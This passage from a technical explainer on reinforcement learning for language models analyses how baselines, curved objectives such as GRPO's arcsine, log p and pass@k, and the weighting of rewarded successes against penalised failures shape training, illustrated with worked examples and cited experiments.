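= b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

Rewarding only successes, with +1 and 0, has the same expected gradient as penalising only failures, with 0 and −1, because the second scheme is the first with a baseline of 1 subtracted. The individual updates differ. Suppose one logit determines the success rate $p$. A rewarded success raises the logit by the step size times $1-p$, and a penalised failure raises it by the step size times $p$.

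| Success rate | +1 for success, 0 for failure | 0 for success, −1 for failure | Average of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 in 10% of rollouts | +0.1 in 90% of rollouts | +0.09 |
| 90% | +0.1 in 90% of rollouts | +0.9 in 10% of rollouts | +0.09 |

At a success rate of 10%, the updates have a standard deviation of 0.27 if the code rewards only successes and 0.03 if it penalises only failures. At 90%, the figures are reversed. So the updates vary less when the code rewards or penalises the more common outcome. GRPO removes this difference because both schemes produce the same advantages in every group.

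The identity requires on-policy rollouts, so it can fail when the code reuses old rollouts and limits how far each response's probability may move. It also doesn't cover code that subtracts a baseline and then discards the updates from failures, because the discarded updates do not average to zero.

### Baselines with equal noise can lead to different policies

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the amount of noise a baseline removes does not fully describe its effect, though researchers judged baselines mainly on that for a long time. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value $b^*$, so baselines of $b^*+0.5$ and $b^*-0.5$ have the same expected update and the same variance.

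Chung and colleagues compared the two baselines on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy began with a strong preference for the worst action and less than a 1% chance of picking the best. They used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update to an action's logit by the action's probability, making updates to unlikely actions very large. In fifteen runs with the higher baseline, the policy always reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. With the lower baseline, it settled quickly, but in some runs it settled on the action worth 0.7. Even with $b^*$, the policy sometimes settled on the wrong action.

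This happens because the baseline determines whether a mediocre choice becomes more or less likely. With a low baseline, almost any reward is above it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. With a high baseline, the rewards for most choices fall below it, so those choices become less likely and the policy keeps trying alternatives.

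A smaller example shows how quickly a policy can come to favour a worse action. Two actions are worth 1 and 0, the baseline is −1, and the policy starts at 50% for each. The worse action then has an advantage of +1, so choosing it makes it more likely. With a step size of 0.5, choosing it three times in a row lowers the probability of the better action from 50% to 27%, 16% and then 9%. Chung and colleagues ran this problem 100 times at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse action, in order from the smallest step size to the largest. Any baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because choosing the worse action would then have made it less likely.

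Subtracting a baseline of −1 from rewards of 1 and 0 is the same as using rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. So if a designer makes every reward positive and the code subtracts nothing, they are using a committal baseline without having chosen one. Rewards of 0 and −1 have the same best policy but encourage continued exploration.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) studies the most common baseline, the policy's own expected reward. The paper proves that with this baseline and suitable step sizes, the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1. Without a baseline, it can settle permanently on a worse action. Lower variance can't explain the difference, because the variance is unbounded in both cases. Mei and colleagues argue that the baseline makes updates less aggressive, which stops any action's probability from shrinking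 so fast that the policy never tries that action again.

GRPO's group average estimates that same expected reward, which is somewhat reassuring, but these proofs concern the natural policy gradient on small problems. Chung and colleagues also observed committal behaviour with the ordinary policy gradient, though they prove that the method still converges to the better action on the two-action problem.

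An expected-reward baseline does not protect every method either. Hsu and colleagues tested PPO on a choice between 100 actions, of which half were worth 0, one was worth 1, and the rest were worth about 0.5. An action worth 0.5 is well above average at the start, so whenever a batch missed the best action, PPO made the 0.5 actions more likely and the best one harder to find. It got stuck on the 0.5 actions in about half of the runs. Cutting the step size to a hundredth still left 15% of runs stuck, but replacing PPO's limit on probability ratios with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy led to the best action in all 20 runs.

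## Choosing a curved objective over returns or success rates

Maximising the average return treats every extra point as equally valuable. A designer who wants a policy that avoids disasters can instead apply a curved function to each return before averaging, which changes how much risk the policy takes. If the goal is a model that solves some problems of every kind instead of all the problems of one kind, the designer can apply a curved function to the success rate on each prompt, after averaging over attempts. This changes how much each prompt counts in training.

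### Curves over returns

Suppose one action returns 4 for certain and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average return, 5. If the designer takes the square root of each return before averaging, the certain return is worth 2 and the gamble only 1.58, so the best policy takes the certain return. The square root makes the policy averse to risk because it flattens as returns grow, while a curve that steepens, such as the square, makes the policy seek risk.

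The square root depends on where zero is. After adding 10 to every return, the sure thing is worth 3.74 and the gamble 3.82, and the best policy gambles. Exponential utility avoids this problem:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right].$$

Here $G$ is the return. The policy avoids risk when $\beta$ is negative and seeks it when $\beta$ is positive. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $U_\beta$ is roughly the average return plus $\beta/2$ times its variance. The gamble is worth 3.80 at $\beta=-0.1$ and 6.20 at $\beta=0.1$, and the best policy switches to the sure thing when $\beta$ falls below about −0.08. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to $U_\beta$, so the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying every return by a positive constant can change the ranking, because it has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that constant.

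Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst share $\alpha$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_c\left\{c-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(c-G,\,0)\right]\right\}.$$

With $\alpha=80\%$, the gamble's worst outcomes include all its zeros and some of its tens, and average 3.75. The gamble beats the sure 4 only if $\alpha$ is above 83%.

A small $\alpha$ slows learning. At 10%, only about six of 64 rollouts contribute to an update. If the policy gets a return of 0 in 30% of its rollouts, the worst 10% all have the same return, so the update is zero and training can stall while the policy is still poor. A designer could start with $\alpha$ at 100%, which is the ordinary average, and lower it as the policy improves.

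When an attempt can only succeed or fail, applying an increasing curve to each return can't change the best policy, because success still earns more than failure. With three outcomes, the curve can change the best policy. If a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, exponential utility with $\beta=-1$ raises the break-even confidence for answering from 50% to 73%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2.72 would have the same effect. When an episode has a single reward, transforming returns is equivalent to choosing different reward values.

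A curve has a new effect when the return is a sum of several rewards, because it applies to the total and the best choice can then depend on what the policy has already earned. With the square root, the sure 4 is better for a policy that has earned nothing, but the gamble is better for one that has already earned 100, with an expected square root of 10.24 against 10.20. The policy therefore needs access to its running total to act well. With exponential utility and no discounting, the better choice is the same at every total.

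### KTO

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains language models using a curve from prospect theory. According to this theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive to further changes as gains or losses grow, and give losses more weight than gains.

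KTO learns from a fixed set of responses, each with a label of desirable or undesirable. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier a response is under the current policy than under the starting model. The reference point $z$ is an estimate of the policy's average drift from the starting model. Training maximises the average of

$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(\ell-z))\ \text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z-\ell))\ \text{ if undesirable},$$

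where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Here $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two $\lambda$ weights set the balance between good and bad examples.

The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.018 when $\beta(\ell-z)$ is 4 or −4. A response that the policy already strongly favours or avoids therefore has little effect on training. This limits the damage from mislabelled examples but can also leave hard examples unlearned.

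Setting $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$ makes the KTO objective loss-averse, and equal weights remove the loss aversion. In either case, the curve applies to changes in a response's probability, not to the payoffs of a gamble, so a model trained with KTO won't necessarily avoid risky actions.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO) on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Later in 2024, Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen compared several methods while introducing their own, SimPO, and found that KTO scored below DPO on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark in all four of their setups. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the curve, because KTO and DPO also differ in how they use the data. KTO's clearest practical advantage is that it can learn from approval or disapproval of single responses, while DPO needs pairs of responses.

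### Curves over success rates

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, a model has a success rate $p$ on each prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training methods maximise the average of some increasing curve $h(p)$ over prompts. The gradient for a prompt is $h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$, so the curve's slope at $p$ determines the prompt's weight.

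REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, maximises the success rate $p$ itself. Rejection sampling averages over only the correct answers in each group, which roughly maximises $\log p$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which roughly maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

To derive the GRPO result, replace the group's average and spread with their true values, $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected update is then

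$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

The first step holds because the average of $r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of the success rate, and subtracting $p$ from $r$ doesn't change that average. The second step uses the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

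The table gives the slopes of these curves and of pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

| Objective | Slope at p = 0.1 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\log p$ (rejection sampling) | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (GRPO) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| pass@8 | 3.8 | 0.06 | Near 0 |

Under $\log p$, a prompt the model solves 10% of the time gets nine times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. Under GRPO, the two get equal weight, and both get more than a prompt of medium difficulty.

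GRPO still learns most from medium prompts because $\nabla_\theta p$ is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If a single logit determines the success rate, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$. At the three success rates in the table, the logit moves in proportion to 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 under REINFORCE, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 under GRPO, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under $\log p$.

These curves assume a large group of answers per prompt, and they are flatter when the group is small. With eight answers per prompt and a 1% success rate, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives GRPO a slope of 2.6, compared with 10 for the arcsine. Rejection sampling with $M$ answers has a slope of $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$, which is at most $M$. In the same setting its slope is 7.7, compared with 100 for $\log p$. Matching $\log p$ exactly would require sampling until a set number of answers were correct, but at a 1%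 success rate each correct answer would take 100 attempts on average.

A designer can also choose a curve first and derive the advantages from it. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) does this by multiplying GRPO's advantages by $h'(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $h$ is the chosen curve and $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group. With two correct answers out of eight, GRPO's advantages are +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for incorrect ones. The multiplier for $\log p$ is 1.73, which changes them to +3 and −1. The multiplier for pass@8 is 0.46, which changes them to +0.80 and −0.27.

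### Training for several attempts

Pass@k is a natural objective when users can sample several answers and a checker can pick out a correct one. Its slope is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is correct. A model that solves a prompt half the time already has a pass@8 of 99.6% on that prompt, so training for pass@8 puts almost all its weight on prompts that the model rarely solves.

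Training for pass@k can make single answers worse, *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues, because an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 10% to 11% on a hard prompt but lowers it from 90% to 88% on an easy one. The average falls by half a percentage point. But pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, rises from 57% to 61% on the hard prompt and stays near 100% on the easy one, so training for pass@8 favours the update.

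Ordinary training can have the opposite effect. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests its code passed. On held-out problems from CodeContests, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. An all-or-nothing reward for passing every test produced a pass@1 of only 9.2%.

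Bagirov and colleagues trained for max@k, the expected highest reward among $k$ attempts, because partial credit worked better. Suppose one policy always passes half the tests, and another passes 90% of them in a tenth of its attempts and 40% in the rest. The first policy has the higher average reward (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher max@8 (0.68 against 0.50).

The method also corrects approximately for reusing old rollouts. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, it raised max@128 from 0.619 to 0.710. The best alternative designed for several attempts reached 0.673, but had a slightly higher average reward for single attempts (0.160 compared with 0.146).

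The headline comparison understates how well plain GRPO can perform. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, one pass through the data gave a max@128 of 0.616 with the new objective and 0.608 with plain GRPO. Four passes with plain GRPO reached 0.627. Training longer with plain GRPO may therefore help as much as changing the objective, at least on this benchmark.

A risk-seeking objective can also improve results when a policy gets several attempts at each prompt. If the logarithm in exponential utility is applied separately to each prompt, the objective is a curved function of the success rate, even when attempts can only succeed or fail. With $\beta=2$, its slope is 1.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.5 at 90%, so the same improvement counts for more on a harder prompt. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a risk-sensitive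 version of GRPO with the standard one on five models and six benchmarks. The risk-sensitive version consistently scored higher on pass@k. With more than 256 attempts, standard GRPO fell below several of the starting models, while the risk-sensitive version stayed above them. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the risk-sensitive version also failed to beat the starting model when the number of attempts was large.

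### Giving hard prompts more weight

Training on $\log p$ avoids having to choose a value of $k$, because its gradient combines the gradients of every pass@k:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k .$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a method called MaxRL. It divides each advantage by the group's success rate, whereas GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. With $N$ answers per prompt and no baseline, MaxRL's average update includes the first $N$ terms of the sum, so sampling more answers both changes the objective and reduces noise. *RL2ML* (2026) extends this property to other objectives between $p$ and $\log p$.

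On image classification, where the gradient of $\log p$ can be computed exactly, MaxRL with many samples closely matched training on the exact gradient, while REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting point. A small model trained on a million mazes did better with MaxRL and four attempts per maze than with a REINFORCE variant and 128 attempts. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the starting model and GRPO. Given a perfect checker, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to get the same results.

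*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, treats every possible score as a threshold and maximises the logarithm of the chance of exceeding it, averaged over all thresholds. At each threshold, the responses that exceed it share one unit of credit, so a response earns more credit for a high score that few others reach.

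For example, if four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, subtracting the average gives the third an advantage of +0.075, so training makes it slightly more likely. Under TailRL its advantage is −0.033, and only the best response becomes more likely. Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that TailRL learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise average reward failed. When the task was to make programs faster, TailRL's best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original, while GRPO and a REINFORCE variant ended up copying the original program.

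Extra weight on hard prompts doesn't always help. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) compared several weightings at different starting points.

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic puzzles | 2.5% | About 80% with extra weight on hard prompts, 74% with GRPO |
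| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 1.3% | Slightly better than GRPO |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 38% | 53% to 56% with every method |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, competition mathematics | About 30% | No clear difference |

The last two results don't contradict the MaxRL experiments, because Heckel and colleagues measured only single answers, while MaxRL's largest gains were in repeated attempts.

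On the puzzles, the balance between hard and easy prompts seems to have mattered. Weighting prompts by $1/(p(1-p))$ did no better than GRPO. At a 10% success rate this weight is about 11, close to the slope of 10 for $\log p$, but it is also about 11 at 90%, where the slope of $\log p$ is about 1.1.

Heckel and colleagues also explain in theory why the starting point matters. In their model of a single prompt, the success rate rises at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)\,w(p)$, where $p$ is the success rate and $w$ is the prompt's weight. Every method has the same total weight between the start and the target. Under these assumptions, GRPO's weight reaches the target in the fewest updates. But when successes are rare, many groups contain none. If an update at success rate $p$ therefore takes an amount of sampling proportional to $1/p$, the fastest weight is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which they call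 Sqrt-R. The table applies their model to a rise from 1% to 90%, with the fastest method in each column set to 1.

| Objective or weight | Relative number of updates | Relative sampling cost |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (GRPO) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sqrt-R | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| $\log p$ | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The amount of sampling needed to raise accuracy from 10% to 90% differs by no more than 20%, which is consistent with the small differences among models that started at a higher accuracy.

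Experiments disagree about whether to skip prompts where every sampled answer is wrong. MaxRL skips them, and its developers found that this worked better. Heckel and colleagues gave all the wrong answers a negative advantage, and found that skipping these groups hurt performance on the puzzles. But on school mathematics, they had to skip them for the first 50 or 100 updates because such groups dominated training. For $\log p$, skipping makes little difference to the average update. With 16 answers and a success rate of 1%, it reduces the prompt's slope from 14.9 to 14.0. The noise in individual updates, or their effect on other prompts, may therefore matter more, so it makes sense to test both options.

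### When the curve changes the best policy

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these curves to plain $p$. If a model is flexible enough, the best policy under every increasing curve is to answer every prompt correctly every time, so the choice of curve affects only the path that training takes.

That argument fails when the model can't do well on every prompt at once. Suppose it can reach either a 90% success rate on one prompt and 10% on another, or 45% on both.

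| Average over the two prompts | 90% and 10% | 45% and 45% | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 90% and 10% |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 1.57 | 1.47 | 90% and 10% |
| $\log p$ | −1.20 | −0.80 | 45% and 45% |
| pass@8 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 45% and 45% |

The first option is better if users see only one answer and every prompt is equally important. In that case, training on $\log p$ lowers accuracy by five percentage points. With eight attempts and a reliable checker, the second option solves nearly every prompt.

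A KL penalty also makes the curve matter, even with a single prompt, because the best policy now balances success against drift from the starting model. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out this balance for GRPO. If $p_0$ is the starting success rate and $\beta$ is now the weight of the KL penalty, each round of training gives

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right),$$

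leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula assumes that each round finds the best policy for the advantages it has. With $\beta=1$ and a start of 10%, the success rate jumps to 76%, drops to 53% and settles at 45%. Mroueh proves that the rate at which it settles is always above the starting rate.

The same balance for the other curves, again with a KL weight of 1, gives different results.

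| Objective | Final success rate from 10% | Final success rate from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 23% | 73% |
| $\log p$ | 48% | 78% |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (GRPO) | 45% | Nearly 100% |

GRPO's slope grows without limit as the success rate approaches 100%, so on prompts that start at 50%, the reward outweighs the penalty at every success rate from there to 100%. Under $\log p$, the slope falls towards 1, and the penalty preserves some of the starting model's behaviour. Developers often use a much smaller KL weight, which brings all these figures closer to 100%.

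The calculation does not apply the curve to the KL penalty. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that subtracting the penalty from the rewards before GRPO standardises them changes the objective, because the curve then distorts the penalty too. They add it to the advantages afterwards, and penalise each token for the drift that follows it as well as its own, since an early word can make the rest of a response unusual. The method improved pass@16 on mathematics problems in their main test with a large model.

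The curve can also matter because training stops before it reaches the best policy. The MaxRL researchers trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on a fixed set of school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO and the REINFORCE variant reached their highest single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes, when MaxRL was still behind. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving to the end, so a designer who compared the methods after 10 passes would have chosen one of the other two.

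## Weighting successes against failures in the update

Besides weighting each prompt according to its success rate, training code can weight a prompt's right answers against its wrong ones. It might discard every failure, count each success at a tenth of its value, or double the penalties after subtracting the baseline. These weights often don't change which policy is best, but they can affect how varied the policy's answers remain and whether training stays stable.

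### One reward and one penalty

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, one right answer 30% of the time, and a different right answer 10% of the time. The table shows two separate updates, each starting from this policy and using a single rollout, no baseline, and a step size of 1.

| | Wrong answer | First right answer | Second right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
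| Change in logit after +1 on the first right answer | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| New probability | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Change in logit after −1 on the wrong answer | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| New probability | 44% | 44% | 12% |

The reward raises the total share of right answers from 40% to 68%, and the penalty raises it from 40% to 56%. But the reward makes the second right answer less likely, while the penalty makes it more likely. The first right answer starts out three times as likely as the second, and becomes 6.7 times as likely after the reward or 3.7 times after the penalty. The reward lowers entropy slightly, from 1.30 to 1.28 bits, and the penalty raises it from 1.30 to 1.41 bits.

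Penalties preserve variety when they fall on common mistakes, but can reduce it when they fall on rare ones. In the previous example, the penalty spread probability because the wrong answer was the most likely one. Suppose instead that the policy gives one right answer 80% of the time, and another right answer and a wrong answer 10% each. Penalising the wrong answer then raises the first right answer to 92%, cuts the other to 6%, and halves the entropy from 0.92 to 0.46 bits.

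### Training on successes alone or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only on its wrong answers, with a penalty of 1. Both copies used the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. A third scheme, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both right and wrong answers but cut the reward for right ones to 0.1. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one attempt and in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are American school competitions.

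| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
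| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

The failure-only model never trained on a right answer, yet its accuracy on MATH with one attempt rose 12.5 percentage points, almost as much as GRPO's. With 256 attempts it matched the starting model, while the success-only model scored 5.7 points lower. The success-only model was already behind the starting model at four attempts, 81.6% to 83.7%. Its entropy dropped quickly during training, while the failure-only model's stayed close to its initial level, with PPO and GRPO in between.

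The competition results at 256 attempts are less informative because the benchmarks are small. AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME 2025 has only 30, so the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% on AIME 2025 is a single problem.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. They trained and tested it with reasoning switched off. Failure-only training raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% the model scored before this training with reasoning switched on. Success-only training didn't improve its accuracy and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23. They suggest that rewarding successes strengthens whatever the model already does most often, at the expense of better abilities that it seldom uses.

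Penalties alone don't ruin the model's writing, even though every token in a wrong solution gets the same −1, including the many that are fine. This is because the size of the update depends on how likely the token was. A token with a probability of 99% has its logit reduced by 0.01, and one with a probability of 40% has its logit reduced by 0.6. Penalties therefore have little effect on grammar, because the model gives grammatical tokens high probabilities. They also do little to correct mistakes to which the model gives high probabilities.

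Many systems use an entropy bonus to keep a policy varied. In the three-answer example, the bonus would lower the wrong answer's logit by 0.23 and raise the others by 0.09 and 0.14, with the larger increase going to the least likely answer whether or not it makes sense. A penalty on the wrong answer would instead raise the likelier alternative more.

The comparison with GRPO and PPO isn't clean. Those two runs included a small KL penalty, which Zhu and colleagues left out of the success-only and failure-only runs because those runs did better without it. The paper also has no run that weights successes and failures equally, at +1 and −1, with everything else unchanged, so the gain from cutting the weight on successes to a tenth is hard to separate from the gain from dropping GRPO's rescaling. Failure-only training got worse after hundreds of updates, while Weighted-REINFORCE did not. All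 the models are from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematical reasoning.

A designer can't reproduce Weighted-REINFORCE by setting the rewards in GRPO to +0.1 and −1. GRPO standardises the rewards, which produces the same advantages whichever two values the designer chooses, so the code has to apply the weight after standardising.

### Why equal averages lead to different policies

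Because of the baseline identity, success-only and failure-only training make the same update on average. In the three-answer example, both move the three logits by an average of −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06 per rollout. Weighted-REINFORCE's average update is 1.1 times this update.

Real training departs from that average in several ways, and the experiments don't reveal how much each contributes.

With either rewards or penalties, the logit of the first right answer rises by an average of 0.12 per rollout relative to the logit of the second. Sampling noise gives that change a standard deviation of 0.57 with rewards but only 0.10 with penalties, because a reward always favors one right answer over the other. If the first answer happens to be sampled a few extra times in a run, it becomes more likely and is sampled more often from then on.

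This drift continues after the policy stops making mistakes. Suppose it gives two right answers with equal probability and never a wrong one. Failure-only training then makes no updates, but success-only training still rewards whichever answer it samples, which makes the other less likely. The average change is zero, but with a step size of 0.1, a hundred single-rollout updates typically leave the two answers at about 70% and 30%, and nothing pushes them back towards equal probability. This is a mild case of the committal behaviour that low baselines cause. GRPO avoids it on solved problems because a group in which every answer is right produces no update.

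Zhu and colleagues split each batch into smaller parts and updated the model on each in turn, so the later updates used rollouts from a slightly older policy. PPO's clipping applied to those updates, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the probability ratio. The upper limit holds back rare tokens far more than common ones, which rewards can keep strengthening. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% never reaches the limit, which would be 108%.

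DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, so an update can increase the probability of rare successes by more. *Clip-low Increases Entropy and Clip-high Decreases Entropy* (2025) finds that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it. It also finds that the second effect is stronger with the usual limits, so entropy falls even when the rewards are random. A designer who sees entropy falling could therefore change the limits before changing the rewards.

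**Averaging over length.** The losses in Zhu and colleagues' paper divide each response's update by its number of tokens. A right answer of 200 tokens gets five times as much reward per token as one of 1,000 tokens, so success-only training favours short right answers. Failure-only training penalises short wrong answers most per token, which leaves longer responses relatively more likely. Dividing by length also means the two average updates are no longer equal. Dr. GRPO, another variant, removes this division.

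### Responses that training never samples

Eight rollouts cover very little of what a language model might write. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, work out what an update does to the responses that it misses. They treat each complete response $b$ as one option with its own logit $h_b$ and probability $\pi_b$, and assume that the sampled responses all differ. With a step size of $\eta$, the logit changes by

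$$\Delta h_b = \eta\left[\,\mathbf{1}(b \text{ sampled})\,A_b - C\,\pi_b\right],$$

where $C$ is the sum of the advantages in the group. The first term applies only to sampled responses. The second applies to every response, and in GRPO it is zero, because advantages measured from the group's average add up to zero. GRPO therefore leaves the logit of an unsampled response where it was.

In a group of two right and six wrong answers, the right ones have advantages of +1.73 each, or +3.46 together, and the wrong ones total −3.46, so the sum $C$ is 0. If the right answers' advantages are cut to a tenth, $C$ becomes −3.12. With the update averaged over the eight rollouts and a step size of 1, the logit of an unsampled response with a probability of 5% then rises by about 0.02. If the right answers' advantages are instead multiplied by ten, $C$ becomes +31.2 and the same logit falls by about 0.19.

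Each unsampled response gains probability in proportion to its current probability, whether it is right or wrong, and its correctness can be checked only if it is sampled later. A neural network also shares its parameters between responses, so GRPO can change the probability of a response it has never sampled if that response resembles one it has. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such changes contain no information about whether the unsampled response is correct.

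The sum $C$ also matters within responses. If all eight rollouts open with the same sentence, that sentence receives all eight advantages. In GRPO these advantages cancel, and the update concentrates where right and wrong answers differ. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) examines this way of assigning credit to individual tokens. If the weight on successes is cut to a tenth, the shared opening receives a net penalty even though both right answers used it. The penalty is small for tokens the model is already sure of, but it recurs in every such group.

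### Testing unequal weights in GRPO

Yu and colleagues tested giving right answers more weight and less weight on MATH problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Multiplying the advantages of right answers by ten made the Qwen model's entropy fall faster than in any other run and hurt its results at more than 16 attempts on MATH and AIME 2025. Dividing those advantages by ten raised its pass@16 on MATH from 90.3% to 92.8%. Whether this reduced weighting also helped at 256 attempts is unclear, because it scored 94.5% and the paper reports GRPO's score as 92.4% in one place and 95.0% in another. With the Llama model, every method scored below the starting model at 256 attempts, but the reduced weighting came closest.

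They also checked whether higher entropy alone could explain the improvement. A run with an entropy bonus, tuned to nearly match the entropy of the failure-heavy run, reached only 88.4% at 16 attempts, worse than plain GRPO, and the bonus often led the model to repeat itself. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an entropy bonus favours unlikely tokens regardless of merit.

However, the tests changed the size of the update as well as the balance between successes and failures. When the code multiplies successes by one weight and failures by another, the average update for a prompt still points towards a higher success rate, but its size is proportional to the sum of the two sets of advantages.

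| Success rate on the prompt | GRPO | Successes at a tenth | Successes times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.6 | 30.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

These figures assume a large group. Cutting the weight on successes to a tenth removes most of the total weight from hard prompts and very little from easy ones. Multiplying it by ten makes every update larger, by far the most on hard prompts, so the faster loss of entropy in that run may come partly from larger steps, although the optimiser may have offset some of the difference. A designer can test the balance between successes and failures alone by rescaling the weights so that each prompt's total stays the same.

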